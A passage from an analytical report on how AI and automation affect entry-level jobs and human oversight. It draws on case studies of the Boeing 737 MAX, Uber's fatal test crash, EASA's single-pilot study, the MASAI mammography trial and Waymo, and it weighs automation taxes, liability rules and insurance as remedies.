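The studies also measure different things. A 19 per cent gap compares employment in exposed occupations with employment elsewhere, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of young people in exposed jobs lost them. If employment stayed at 100 in exposed occupations but rose from 100 to 120 elsewhere, the gap would be 17 per cent with no net job losses.

Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of hires, which can fall just because firms hire more seniors. But Built In's *Remote Work May Be a Bigger Threat to New Grads Than AI* reports that entry-level hiring itself also fell in their data, by 29 per cent between 2017–2019 and 2023–2025, while senior hiring rose by more than 5 per cent.

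The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people both with and without degrees, and argues that AI is therefore unlikely to be driving the weakness in the labour market for young people. Those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. They are also less likely to have jobs they could do from home, so the rise in their unemployment also counts against remote work as a complete explanation. A general slowdown in hiring would hurt both groups, because beginners depend on new openings more than people who already have jobs.

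Two newer studies that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite give some support to the idea that AI is having an effect. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found a similar pattern by age and industry in government employment records. Researchers in California found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI, whereas the ADP data showed only slower hiring.

Payroll studies also leave out anyone who isn't hired. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) addresses this by measuring exposure to AI by college subject, based on the jobs that earlier graduates took. Researchers can then follow a computer science graduate who ends up working in a shop, whereas a study of software jobs would miss her.

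### What firms do about training

IKEA is often cited as a firm that kept its workers. According to Social Europe, it introduced a customer-service bot in 2021. By the summer of 2026, the bot was handling almost three in four of its users. The company spent two years retraining its 8,500 call-centre workers to take on harder cases and sell interior design by video, instead of laying them off.

Retraining experienced staff probably helped IKEA keep its ability to notice the bot's mistakes, because they had answered the easy calls themselves and knew what a normal problem looked like. But it doesn't show how someone hired today would learn the job. She would start with the calls the bot couldn't resolve, without having practised on the others. IKEA would have to give her that practice, for example by sending her some calls the bot could handle.

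There is better evidence that small changes to training can work when remote work is the obstacle. Lambert and Schindler describe research by Aksoy and colleagues at a fully remote firm, where starting new employees in person raised their later productivity and made them less likely to leave. In a later study by Aksoy and colleagues, one day a month in the office raised productivity and led workers to communicate more with their managers. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI* calls remote work a "much more manageable problem" than large-scale displacement of workers by AI. That seems right, because an employer can bring trainees and senior staff together in person without giving up the savings from AI.

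If AI is the obstacle, the employer has to pay for training that no longer covers its cost. The insurer in the first example would lose $45,000 a year on a trainee with a $35,000 salary. It might accept this loss if she were likely to stay for many years, or if it expected experienced handlers to become scarce and expensive. But a firm that expects AI to need less checking in future would have little reason to accept it.

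### Fewer starts, or fewer future overseers?

So far, the data show fewer people starting in some jobs, but they do not show a shortage of people able to oversee AI. The supply may even be growing for now. In the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, firms in ADP's data employed about 10 per cent more people aged 35 to 49 in June 2026 than in November 2022, and this age group learned the work before AI could do it.

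Any shortage of senior staff would come later, when today's beginners should be taking over. The 11 per cent fall in employment is more relevant to that shortage than the 19 per cent gap, because the number of checkers an insurer needs doesn't depend on how many young people work in warehouses. If 11 per cent fewer people start and the usual share become senior, those years will produce about 11 per cent fewer seniors. The insurer could make up for this by promoting a larger share or hiring people who trained elsewhere. But if it doubles the number of AI drafts in the meantime, even the usual number of seniors would be too few.

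Some of the missing beginners may be starting work late. If so, the gap should close as they reach their late twenties. Among people aged 26 to 30, it was about 5 points in June 2026 and could have been due to chance, but most of them would have started work before the hiring gap grew very large. People in that age group in 2030 will be a much better test.

Even a full recovery in hiring would not show whether novices are still learning the skills they need, because these studies measure employment, not learning. In Ide's model, every novice has a job and the next generation is still less skilled. To find out whether that is happening, researchers would need to record who trains each novice and test the novice's skills without AI a few years later.

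## Safety-critical work: aviation, road vehicles and medical screening

There is unusually detailed evidence about oversight in safety-critical work, where an uncorrected error can kill or injure people. When an airliner crashes, investigators spend months finding out who knew what and publish the results, whereas a wrong refusal letter may go unnoticed.

Cases from different fields are easier to compare if we ask what the firm or health service saved, what the people overseeing the system knew, what they could do in the time available, and who could stop the deployment.

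### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in May 2017 as an update of an airliner that many pilots already flew. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how Boeing arrived at the design. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and are plainly angry with Boeing, but they draw heavily on the company's own emails and test records.

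The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings lose lift. When the sensor indicated a dangerously large angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

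This was conventional automation. The software followed rules that engineers wrote and did not learn from data. The case is still relevant to AI because people had to notice and correct an automated system's mistakes.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. On the Lion Air plane, a mechanic had just fitted a replacement sensor that was off by 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots kept countering it until they could not recover. On the Ethiopian flight, it activated four times in about six minutes.

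The most important saving was in pilot training. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without a simulator session, because this made the aircraft cheaper for airlines to adopt. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required simulator training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

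According to the House committee, Boeing managers rejected an additional speed indicator partly because it might have led to simulator training. In 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might have led to more training and closer scrutiny. In March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Hours earlier, Boeing managers had approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds, but the FAA officials who agreed to the removal didn't know about it. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

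Most MAX pilots didn't know that MCAS existed. The FAA-approved training took about two hours on a computer. An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 per cent of the aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 but told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing and the FAA later judged that the missing alert did not make the aircraft unsafe, but Indonesian investigators found that its absence had left the Lion Air crew with a poorer understanding of the emergency.

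The pilots also had little time to respond. Federal guidance assumes that a pilot will respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and described the result as "catastrophic". The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with its customers or the FAA, although the rules did not require it to.

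The same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, but an off-duty pilot was sitting in the cockpit's spare seat. He recognised the problem and told the crew to switch off the motor that moved the stabiliser. They landed safely. So people could stop MCAS if one of them had attention to spare and knew what to do. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log, and the next day's crew never learned of it.

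The FAA had the power to stop the deployment, but it had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees. At least four of them knew about the ten-second test and did not report it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the employees in this role who responded said they perceived "undue pressure". After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, by which time China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

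The committee blamed production pressure, faulty assumptions about the design and the pilots, concealment, conflicts of interest among the delegated employees, and Boeing's influence over the FAA's managers. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification complied with regulations. Others pointed to poor maintenance at Lion Air and to the pilots, but it is hard to put most of the blame on the pilots when a test pilot had failed at the same task in a simulator.

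This is strong evidence that a commercial incentive can weaken oversight. However, MCAS did not take over a routine task that pilots used to do. Boeing had saved money on preparing the pilots and left them without information they needed, but they had not lost a skill or become complacent. Boeing also lost far more from the crashes and the grounding than the discount would have cost. In January 2020, the company recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

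### Uber's test car in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

A human operator sat behind the wheel of Uber's test car to take over if the system failed. According to press reports after the crash, Uber had put two operators in each test car until late 2017, then cut the number to one. This saved a wage per car but left the remaining operator with more to do and no colleague to notice if she stopped watching the road.

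The operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, but it also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and having no adequate way to deal with their complacency. It attributed all three failings to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The operator's inattention is close to what Bainbridge would have predicted, since her job was to watch a machine that usually required no intervention.

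The operator might still have had time to act. The European Transport Safety Council's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles per hour. At that speed, the car would have been about 100 metres away when it detected her. But according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), the software did not properly identify her as a pedestrian, and Uber had designed it to leave emergency braking to the operator.

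Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 tests. The NTSB (2019) told the Senate that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection.

Arizona could have set conditions for the tests or stopped them, but the NTSB found the state's oversight insufficient. Federal regulators did not require companies to submit a safety plan before testing on public roads. The NTSB called for such a requirement, but it can only recommend rules.

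The Uber case is better evidence than the MAX for the premise that automation weakens attention. But the car was an unfinished system being tested, so the case doesn't show how firms oversee products they consider ready. The effect of the missing second operator is also uncertain. Volvo's brakes might well have saved Herzberg even with nobody watching the road.

### Flying with one pilot awake

Large airliners need at least two pilots, and long flights often carry more so that they can take turns to rest. If one pilot could fly alone while the other slept, airlines might need fewer pilots. According to a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), aircraft manufacturers proposed this for long stretches of cruise flight, when cockpits are already highly automated. They argued that advanced aircraft systems, with new procedures and training, would make it safe, and that it could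 be a step towards having a single pilot for the whole flight.

The study assessed whether flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. According to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), the problems included fatigue, drowsiness, the lack of a second person to catch mistakes, and the chance that the only pilot awake would become incapacitated.

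EASA then paused its work on new rules. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that, before reconsidering, EASA wants cockpits to have automatic backups and systems for managing workload, monitoring the pilot's health and detecting security threats. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, later cited the study in a paper for the assembly of the UN's aviation agency, arguing that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot. Pilots' unions have jobs to protect, but the federation's list of risks largely matches the study's.

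Here, the regulator stopped the deployment before any passengers were exposed to it. The manufacturers had to show that the change was safe, and they could not. The study did not prove that the change was dangerous, so if the regulator had been required to show danger instead, the deployment might have gone ahead on the same evidence. The main cost of waiting is money, because flying with two pilots is already very safe.

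### Mammograms in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce that work without missing more cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that, between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard double reading or screening with AI. The AI sorted mammograms into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

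ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that the AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent in an early analysis and raised the number of cancers detected by 29 per cent in a later one. Dropping every second reading would have cut the workload by about half, so most mammograms must have had just one reader.

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Counting them is the better test of whether the new arrangement misses fewer cancers, because detecting more during screening doesn't prove that it does. Jessie Gommers and colleagues report these counts in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026).

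| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers in the trial | about 82 | about 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | about 80% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The two percentages for accuracy without AI and the 98.5 per cent with AI come from epocrates, a medical reference service. The remaining figures follow from these rates, the group sizes and the 29 per cent increase in detection.

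A difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be due to chance. But the trial aimed to show that AI was not appreciably worse than double reading, and it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* adds that women in the AI group were less likely to be diagnosed with an aggressive or advanced cancer in the two years after screening.

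The same figures imply that screening with AI found about 76 more cancers than standard reading. Some of these might never have caused harm, in which case treating them would not have helped the women. Standard screening might have found others at the next round, when they would have been larger. Researchers will need to follow the women for longer to tell the two kinds apart.

MASAI is evidence against the claim that saving on routine work must weaken oversight. The health service saved almost half of the reading, and the results were at least as good as those of standard screening. Unlike in the laboratory studies of automation bias, the AI made mistakes only as often as it does in real screening. A radiologist still read every mammogram and didn't have to decide in seconds. Because some women received standard screening, the researchers could have seen whether AI was making the results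 worse. They published interim safety results in 2023, three years before the final results.

The trial could not test whether radiologists would still read as well without AI after ten years of working with it, which is the concern the colonoscopy studies raised. Another hospital might also use the AI differently, for example by dropping the second reader for every woman.

### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi saves the operator a driver's entire wage, but nobody on board can correct the car's mistakes. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began carrying the public without drivers in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other cities. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

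The best independent study is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. It compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police, 68 per cent fewer than the about 200 expected if they had crashed as often per mile as human drivers. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less common.

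The difference varied by city. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate, but it had driven relatively few miles there.

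A peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that it found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians. Waymo describes this line of research as its own, so it is reassuring that the IIHS results are similar in direction.

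These comparisons have several weaknesses. IIHS had to decide from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported, and it kept only 22 per cent of the 736 it assessed across all companies. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, which may make them look safer than they are. On the other hand, the human average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or distracted, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a careful taxi driver. Waymo also hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths. Americans have slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles, and at that rate we would expect only about three over Waymo's entire record.

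Regulators have collected data and also taken action. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes since 2021, and in 2025 it relaxed the rule for minor crashes. California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had illegally passed stopped school buses. Because all the cars run similar software, a flaw can affect the whole fleet, though it can also be corrected with a single update.

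### What waiting can cost

If a machine is safer than the people it replaces, delaying it until oversight improves can leave more people hurt. This is the strongest argument against slowing deployment everywhere, and Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of that harm.

EVwire's *Waymo safety update 220 million miles 94 percent fewer crashes* reports Waymo's claim that, over 220 million miles, its cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a difference of 45 crashes. That implies about 48 such crashes for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. The company now drives about 4 million miles a week. If regulators stopped it for a year and people drove those 208 million miles instead, we would expect about 43 more serious crashes at these rates.

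The delay would improve safety only if it prevented more harm than it caused. Waymo's rate of serious crashes would have to rise about sixteenfold to match the human rate. Even if the company had been lucky and its true rate would normally produce nine such crashes over that distance, that rate would still be about 80 per cent below the human one. A small risk of an undiscovered flaw would therefore not justify a long delay.

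The estimate relies on Waymo's own comparison, and it assumes that each taxi ride replaces a car journey. If passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, driverless taxis would prevent fewer crashes. The estimate also assumes that the taxis will be as safe in new places as in the cities where they already run.

A bigger limitation is that nobody had these figures before the cars were on the road. In 2018, Uber could have made the same argument for testing quickly, because a finished driverless car might save many lives, but its own car was not safe enough for the way Uber was using it. The harm from delay is therefore a good reason to expand a system with a strong safety record, but a much weaker reason to skip the tests that would establish one. Waymo built its record partly through supervised driving, which accounted for 25 of its 89 reportable crashes in the IIHS data.

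Waiting can also do harm in breast screening. The MASAI trial detected about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in its AI group, so a country that screened a million women without AI while it waited for the final results might have found about 1,400 fewer cancers. But hospitals could not have known without a trial whether AI would find more cancers or miss more, and if it had missed more, waiting would have spared those women the harm.

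### What separates the cases

| | What it saved | What overseers knew | Time to correct a mistake | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Simulator training | Most pilots had never heard of MCAS | Seconds | The FAA, which lacked key test results |
| Uber's test car | A second operator | The car was experimental | At most a few seconds | Arizona, whose oversight was weak |
| One pilot in cruise | Possibly extra pilots on long flights | Trained, but one would be asleep | Sometimes seconds | EASA, before it began |
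| MASAI | 44% of reading work | How to read a mammogram themselves | No emergency | Researchers, using a comparison group |
| Waymo | The driver | Nobody on board | No human in the car to do so | State and federal regulators |

All of these projects offered a saving, so the commercial incentive can't by itself explain why only some were safe. Skill doesn't explain it either, since the captain of the Lion Air flight had more than 5,100 hours on 737s, while Waymo's passengers need no driving skill.

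A more important difference is whether anyone tested the people and the machine together before relying on them. MASAI compared the whole arrangement, including how radiologists responded to the AI, with existing practice. EASA asked for the same kind of comparison and stopped when the result wasn't good enough. Boeing had tested how a pilot coped with MCAS, but still assumed that pilots would respond quickly.

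The unsafe deployments also depended on one person or one part when nothing else could catch a failure. Uber cut the operators in each test car from two to one and switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Boeing let MCAS act on data from one sensor and did not tell pilots what the system might do. The MASAI trial also removed many second readings, but it used AI to decide which mammograms still needed them. Before a firm removes people, it should therefore establish what will catch errors in their absence.

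It also matters whether the people who can stop a deployment have a source of information other than the firm that profits from it. The FAA relied on Boeing's employees, whereas EASA had its own study and MASAI had a control group. Waymo is an intermediate case, because IIHS did its own analysis but could calculate a crash rate only from mileage that Waymo chose to share.

These conditions seem plausible, but they come from looking back at five cases, and other cases might suggest different ones. They may also apply less well to offices, where mistakes are rarely as urgent but there may be no regulator like EASA to stop a firm from dropping its checks.

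### Why these cases can't show how often deployment goes wrong

Published cases can make accidents look more common than they are. The MAX and Uber cases are well known because people died, and MASAI because researchers ran a large trial. Suppose 1,000 organisations automate safety-critical work and 10 of the projects cause serious accidents. If investigators write a report on each of the 10 and researchers run trials at 5 of the other 990, then 10 of the 15 published cases, or 67 per cent, will involve serious accidents, compared with 1 per cent of all the projects.

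The error can also go the other way, because many failures don't look like accidents. At the rates in the MASAI trial, a clinic that screens 5,000 women a year would expect about 8 interval cancers with AI and about 9 without it. If the clinic's own AI system raised the number to 12, staff could easily attribute the increase to chance, and no outside body would investigate.

Calculating a real failure rate would require counting all deployments and the harm in each, including those where nothing happened. That isn't yet possible even for driverless taxis, whose operators have to report crashes. The IIHS data included 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to count, but IIHS could not say whether 50 was a lot because nobody outside the company knew how far its cars had driven.

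## Taxes, liability and insurance

A regulator such as EASA can stop a risky change to airline cockpits, but no regulator reviews every office that uses AI to write its letters. Governments can instead change what firms pay and let them decide how to use AI, but the charge has to address the cause of the problem. If firms automate too much because they ignore the sales that their layoffs cost other firms, a government could tax automation. If they send out unchecked letters because claimants bear the losses from mistakes, it could make the firms pay for those mistakes.

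### Charging for each automated task

In Falk and Tsoukalas's model of N competing firms, a firm that automates a task saves s but bears only 1/N of the lost sales ℓ. The remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the part of the loss that falls on rivals:

ℓ(1 − 1/N).

Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they do to others. It lowers the firm's gain from automating a task, before the cost of fitting the AI in, to

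s − ℓ/N − ℓ(1 − 1/N) = s − ℓ,

which is what the firms would count if they all decided together.

In the earlier example with ten firms, each task a firm automated saved it 0.7 of a wage and reduced the firms' total sales by 0.35 of a wage. The tax is 0.315 of a wage per automated task, which more than doubles the cost of using AI, and firms automate 35 per cent of tasks instead of 66.5 per cent. If the government returns the revenue in equal payments to all firms, each firm's profit is higher than it would be with no automation by 6.1 per cent of its original wage bill, compared with 1.2 per cent without the tax. If the government keeps the revenue, each firm's profit is lower than with no automation by 4.9 per cent of that wage bill, so firms would have good reason to oppose the tax. Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend the revenue on displaced workers. If that helps workers recover more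 of their pay, each automated task reduces sales by less (ℓ is smaller), and the tax can be lower.

More familiar remedies don't change a firm's decision about automation in this model. A universal basic income raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates another task. It could make the problem worse by attracting more firms to the market, because each would then bear a smaller share of the lost sales. A tax on profits fails because the choice that earns a firm the most before tax also earns it the most after tax.

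Retraining would reduce excess automation, but would eliminate it only if workers recovered all their lost pay. Raising the share they recover from 30 to 65 per cent would halve the excess, from 31.5 to about 16 percentage points. Profit-sharing would help less. Even if workers received all of their firm's profits, the excess would still be about 29 points, because they would spend half of that money elsewhere. These comparisons cover only whether each policy corrects for lost sales, and a basic income may be worth having for other reasons.

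Setting the tax requires an estimate of ℓ, which nobody has. The profit that firms lose grows with the square of the gap between the actual and the best level of automation, so a tax half the right size would remove three-quarters of the loss, but a tax twice the right size would leave the loss as large as with no tax. If displaced workers lose only 15 per cent of their pay, as in the rough estimate from studies of layoffs, the right tax is 0.0675 of a wage. A tax of 0.315 would then cost firms about thirteen times as much profit as no tax, even if the government returned the revenue. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, the right policy would be a subsidy.

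### Smaller taxes for other reasons

Other economists justify a robot tax by its effect on wages and arrive at a much smaller tax. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) models an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government wants to help the routine workers, but it can see only what people earn, not what kind of work they do. If it is too generous to low earners, well-paid people can cut their hours and collect the same support. A robot tax narrows the wage gap, which makes this less attractive and lets the government give routine workers more help.

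Workers in the model choose an occupation before they start work and can't change it. In a 2020 draft of the paper, the best tax is 5.1 per cent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 per cent in the next decade and 0.6 per cent in the third. It then drops to zero, because the workers who chose routine jobs before the policy began have retired. Younger people can still learn other skills, but they would have less reason to if routine workers were treated too generously. A later government would be tempted to extend the tax anyway, because another generation would be unable to change occupation.

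*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) uses the same basic argument but starts from the measured effects of industrial robots on American wages. Its April 2022 draft put the best tax at 3.78 to 6.42 per cent. The published range is 1 to 3.7 per cent of a robot's value, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). The best tax may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then has less effect on wages.

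These results may not carry over to AI in offices. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) notes that earlier automation widened the wage gap between routine and non-routine workers, while AI seems to be narrowing it. In its model, taxing AI becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones.

A government could also stop favouring machines by taxing equipment and labour more evenly, as Acemoglu and colleagues recommended. Dizikes reports that South Korea has reduced its incentives for firms to deploy robots. This approach doesn't require an estimate of ℓ or a definition of AI. But firms would still ignore the sales that others lose because of their layoffs, and ending faster deductions for equipment would have little effect on an insurer that rents its AI by the month.

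### What counts as an automated task?

Under a tax on automated tasks, the insurer would have to tell the tax office how many claims its AI settles. If a handler approves every draft, the insurer could report that the AI settles none. Layoffs would be easier to measure, but a tax triggered by them would miss new insurers that had never employed handlers and firms that stop hiring. Slower hiring explains most of the gap among young workers in the American payroll data.

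Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records, which would make a rough measurement possible. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), by contrast, rates levies on automation as hard to audit and proposes taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Tokens are easier to count, but a long chat about holiday plans may use more of them than a refusal letter, so the tax would no longer match the jobs lost.

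Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, find a similar problem with taxing the electricity that AI uses. A search engine's results may later help train an AI system, and it isn't clear whether the electricity used to produce them should count as AI use. They also warn that firms could move their computing to places with lower taxes. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a tax in one country could push automation abroad and suggest a charge at the border, like those in carbon policy. Such a charge seems harder to collect on written work, such as a letter, than on physical goods like steel.

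Current American proposals mostly do not address which tasks are automated. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, and a plan by Senator Mark Kelly for a fund that technology firms would pay into. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. All three measures would raise money from the AI industry without charging the insurer for replacing a handler.

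A flat charge per automated task also falls on useful automation. Firms would still automate tasks where the savings exceed the charge, but some automation mainly benefits people other than the firm. AI helped the Swedish screening trial find more cancers, and Waymo's cars appear to crash less often than human drivers. The charge would make both AI screening and driverless cars more expensive.

### Who pays when the advice is wrong

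Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, makes companies pay for errors rather than for automating. In the earlier example, a check cost $6, one draft in a thousand was wrong, and the insurer paid $2,000 per error. It would start checking if it had to pay more than $6,000 per error.

The company that made the AI could also have prevented the error, so the law has to divide the damages between the company and the user. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models this problem. The user might be a doctor who buys predictions from the only company that makes them. The AI predicts whether a patient is ill, and the doctor decides how much effort to put into finding out whether an intensive treatment would help.

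If doctors judge the AI's accuracy correctly, the best rule is for the doctor to pay all the damages. This gives her a strong reason to check the AI's output. It also gives the maker a strong reason to improve the AI, because a doctor who pays for its mistakes will pay more for a system that makes fewer of them.

This no longer works if doctors overrate the AI. When it recommends treatment, a doctor values a thorough check at

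her share of the damages × the chance she thinks the AI is wrong × the chance that the check reveals a reason not to treat × the harm.

Suppose that wrongly treating a patient on an AI's advice causes $100,000 of harm, and that a check would reveal a reason not to treat in half of the cases where the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, a check is worth $5,000. A doctor who thinks the AI is wrong one time in twenty values the check at $2,500, even if she pays all the damages. If the AI's maker pays half, she values it at $1,250.

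Shifting liability for damages to the AI's maker therefore directly weakens the doctor's reason to check. The shift's effect on accuracy depends on how she perceives improvements in the AI.

| Improvements look to users | Accuracy if users pay all damages | Accuracy if the maker pays a share |
|---|---|---|
| Bigger than they are | Too high, because users overpay for it | Falls towards the best level |
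| Smaller than they are | Too low | May rise or fall |

In the first case, users may check more even though they bear a smaller share of the damages, because a less accurate AI gives them more reason to. In the second case, the maker wants fewer errors because it now pays for some of them. But users check a more accurate AI less, which costs the maker money, so it may decide not to improve the system.

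The second case seems more likely for very reliable AI. Someone who believes a system is right 99 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 90, would hardly notice an improvement.

The model therefore gives no general rule for splitting damages. The best split depends on how badly users misjudge a particular system, which a legislature is unlikely to know. Courts could instead hold makers liable only if their AI falls below a minimum accuracy, but they would have to work out what minimum is reasonable. Obidzinski and Oytana also point out that a maker with no competitors has no reason to tell customers that they overrate its product.

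Whatever the split, the insurer would still have to get its handlers to do the checking, for example by planting errors.

### Where the law stands

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in the rules on harm from AI, but later withdrew it. Obidzinski and Oytana date the withdrawal to February 2025, while Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, places the formal withdrawal in the second half of that year, during a wider rethink about over-regulation. National law therefore still governs most claims against firms that use AI.

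The EU has revised its Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the new rules treat software, including AI and cloud services, as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it doesn't. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that its later updates cause.

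Many countries have been slow to pass the necessary laws. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had passed them, while ten others had published drafts. Ireland still had no published draft five days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In Britain, the Law Commission proposed similar treatment of software and AI in October 2026, but its final report is not due until late 2027.

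The directive would do little for most people whose claims the insurer wrongly refuses. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* lists the damage covered as death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and corruption of data, but a wrongly refused claim usually causes only financial loss. The directive also makes the AI's manufacturer pay, not a firm that uses the AI without checking it, unless that firm has substantially modified the system. It may therefore encourage manufacturers to improve their AI, but it gives most firms that use AI no new reason to check it.

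### How insurance could reward checking

A home insurer that faces claims over wrong letters would probably buy cover from another company (the underwriter). Suppose the home insurer sends 250,000 AI-drafted letters a year, one in a thousand is wrong, and each wrong letter costs it $10,000 in damages. It would expect to pay $2.5 million a year. Checking every letter would cost $1.5 million, so the home insurer would check them all if it had no cover.

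If the underwriter charges the same premium whether or not the home insurer checks for mistakes, the insurer has no reason to check, because the underwriter pays for the mistakes. But the underwriter could plant errors and base the premium on how many the handlers catch. If they catch 80 per cent, expected damages fall from $2.5 million to $0.5 million. A $2 million discount would more than pay for the checks.

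The home insurer would also see the cost of poor checking in the premium it pays this year, rather than three years later when a court rules on a letter. This could help managers who underestimate rare errors, not just those who expect someone else to pay for them.

AI errors are difficult to underwrite because they may not be independent. An underwriter that insures 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss in a year, can expect to pay about $10 million on average. If the losses are independent, it will rarely pay more than twice that. But if all the firms use the same AI system and any failure would hit them all at once, the underwriter has a 1 per cent chance of owing $1 billion.

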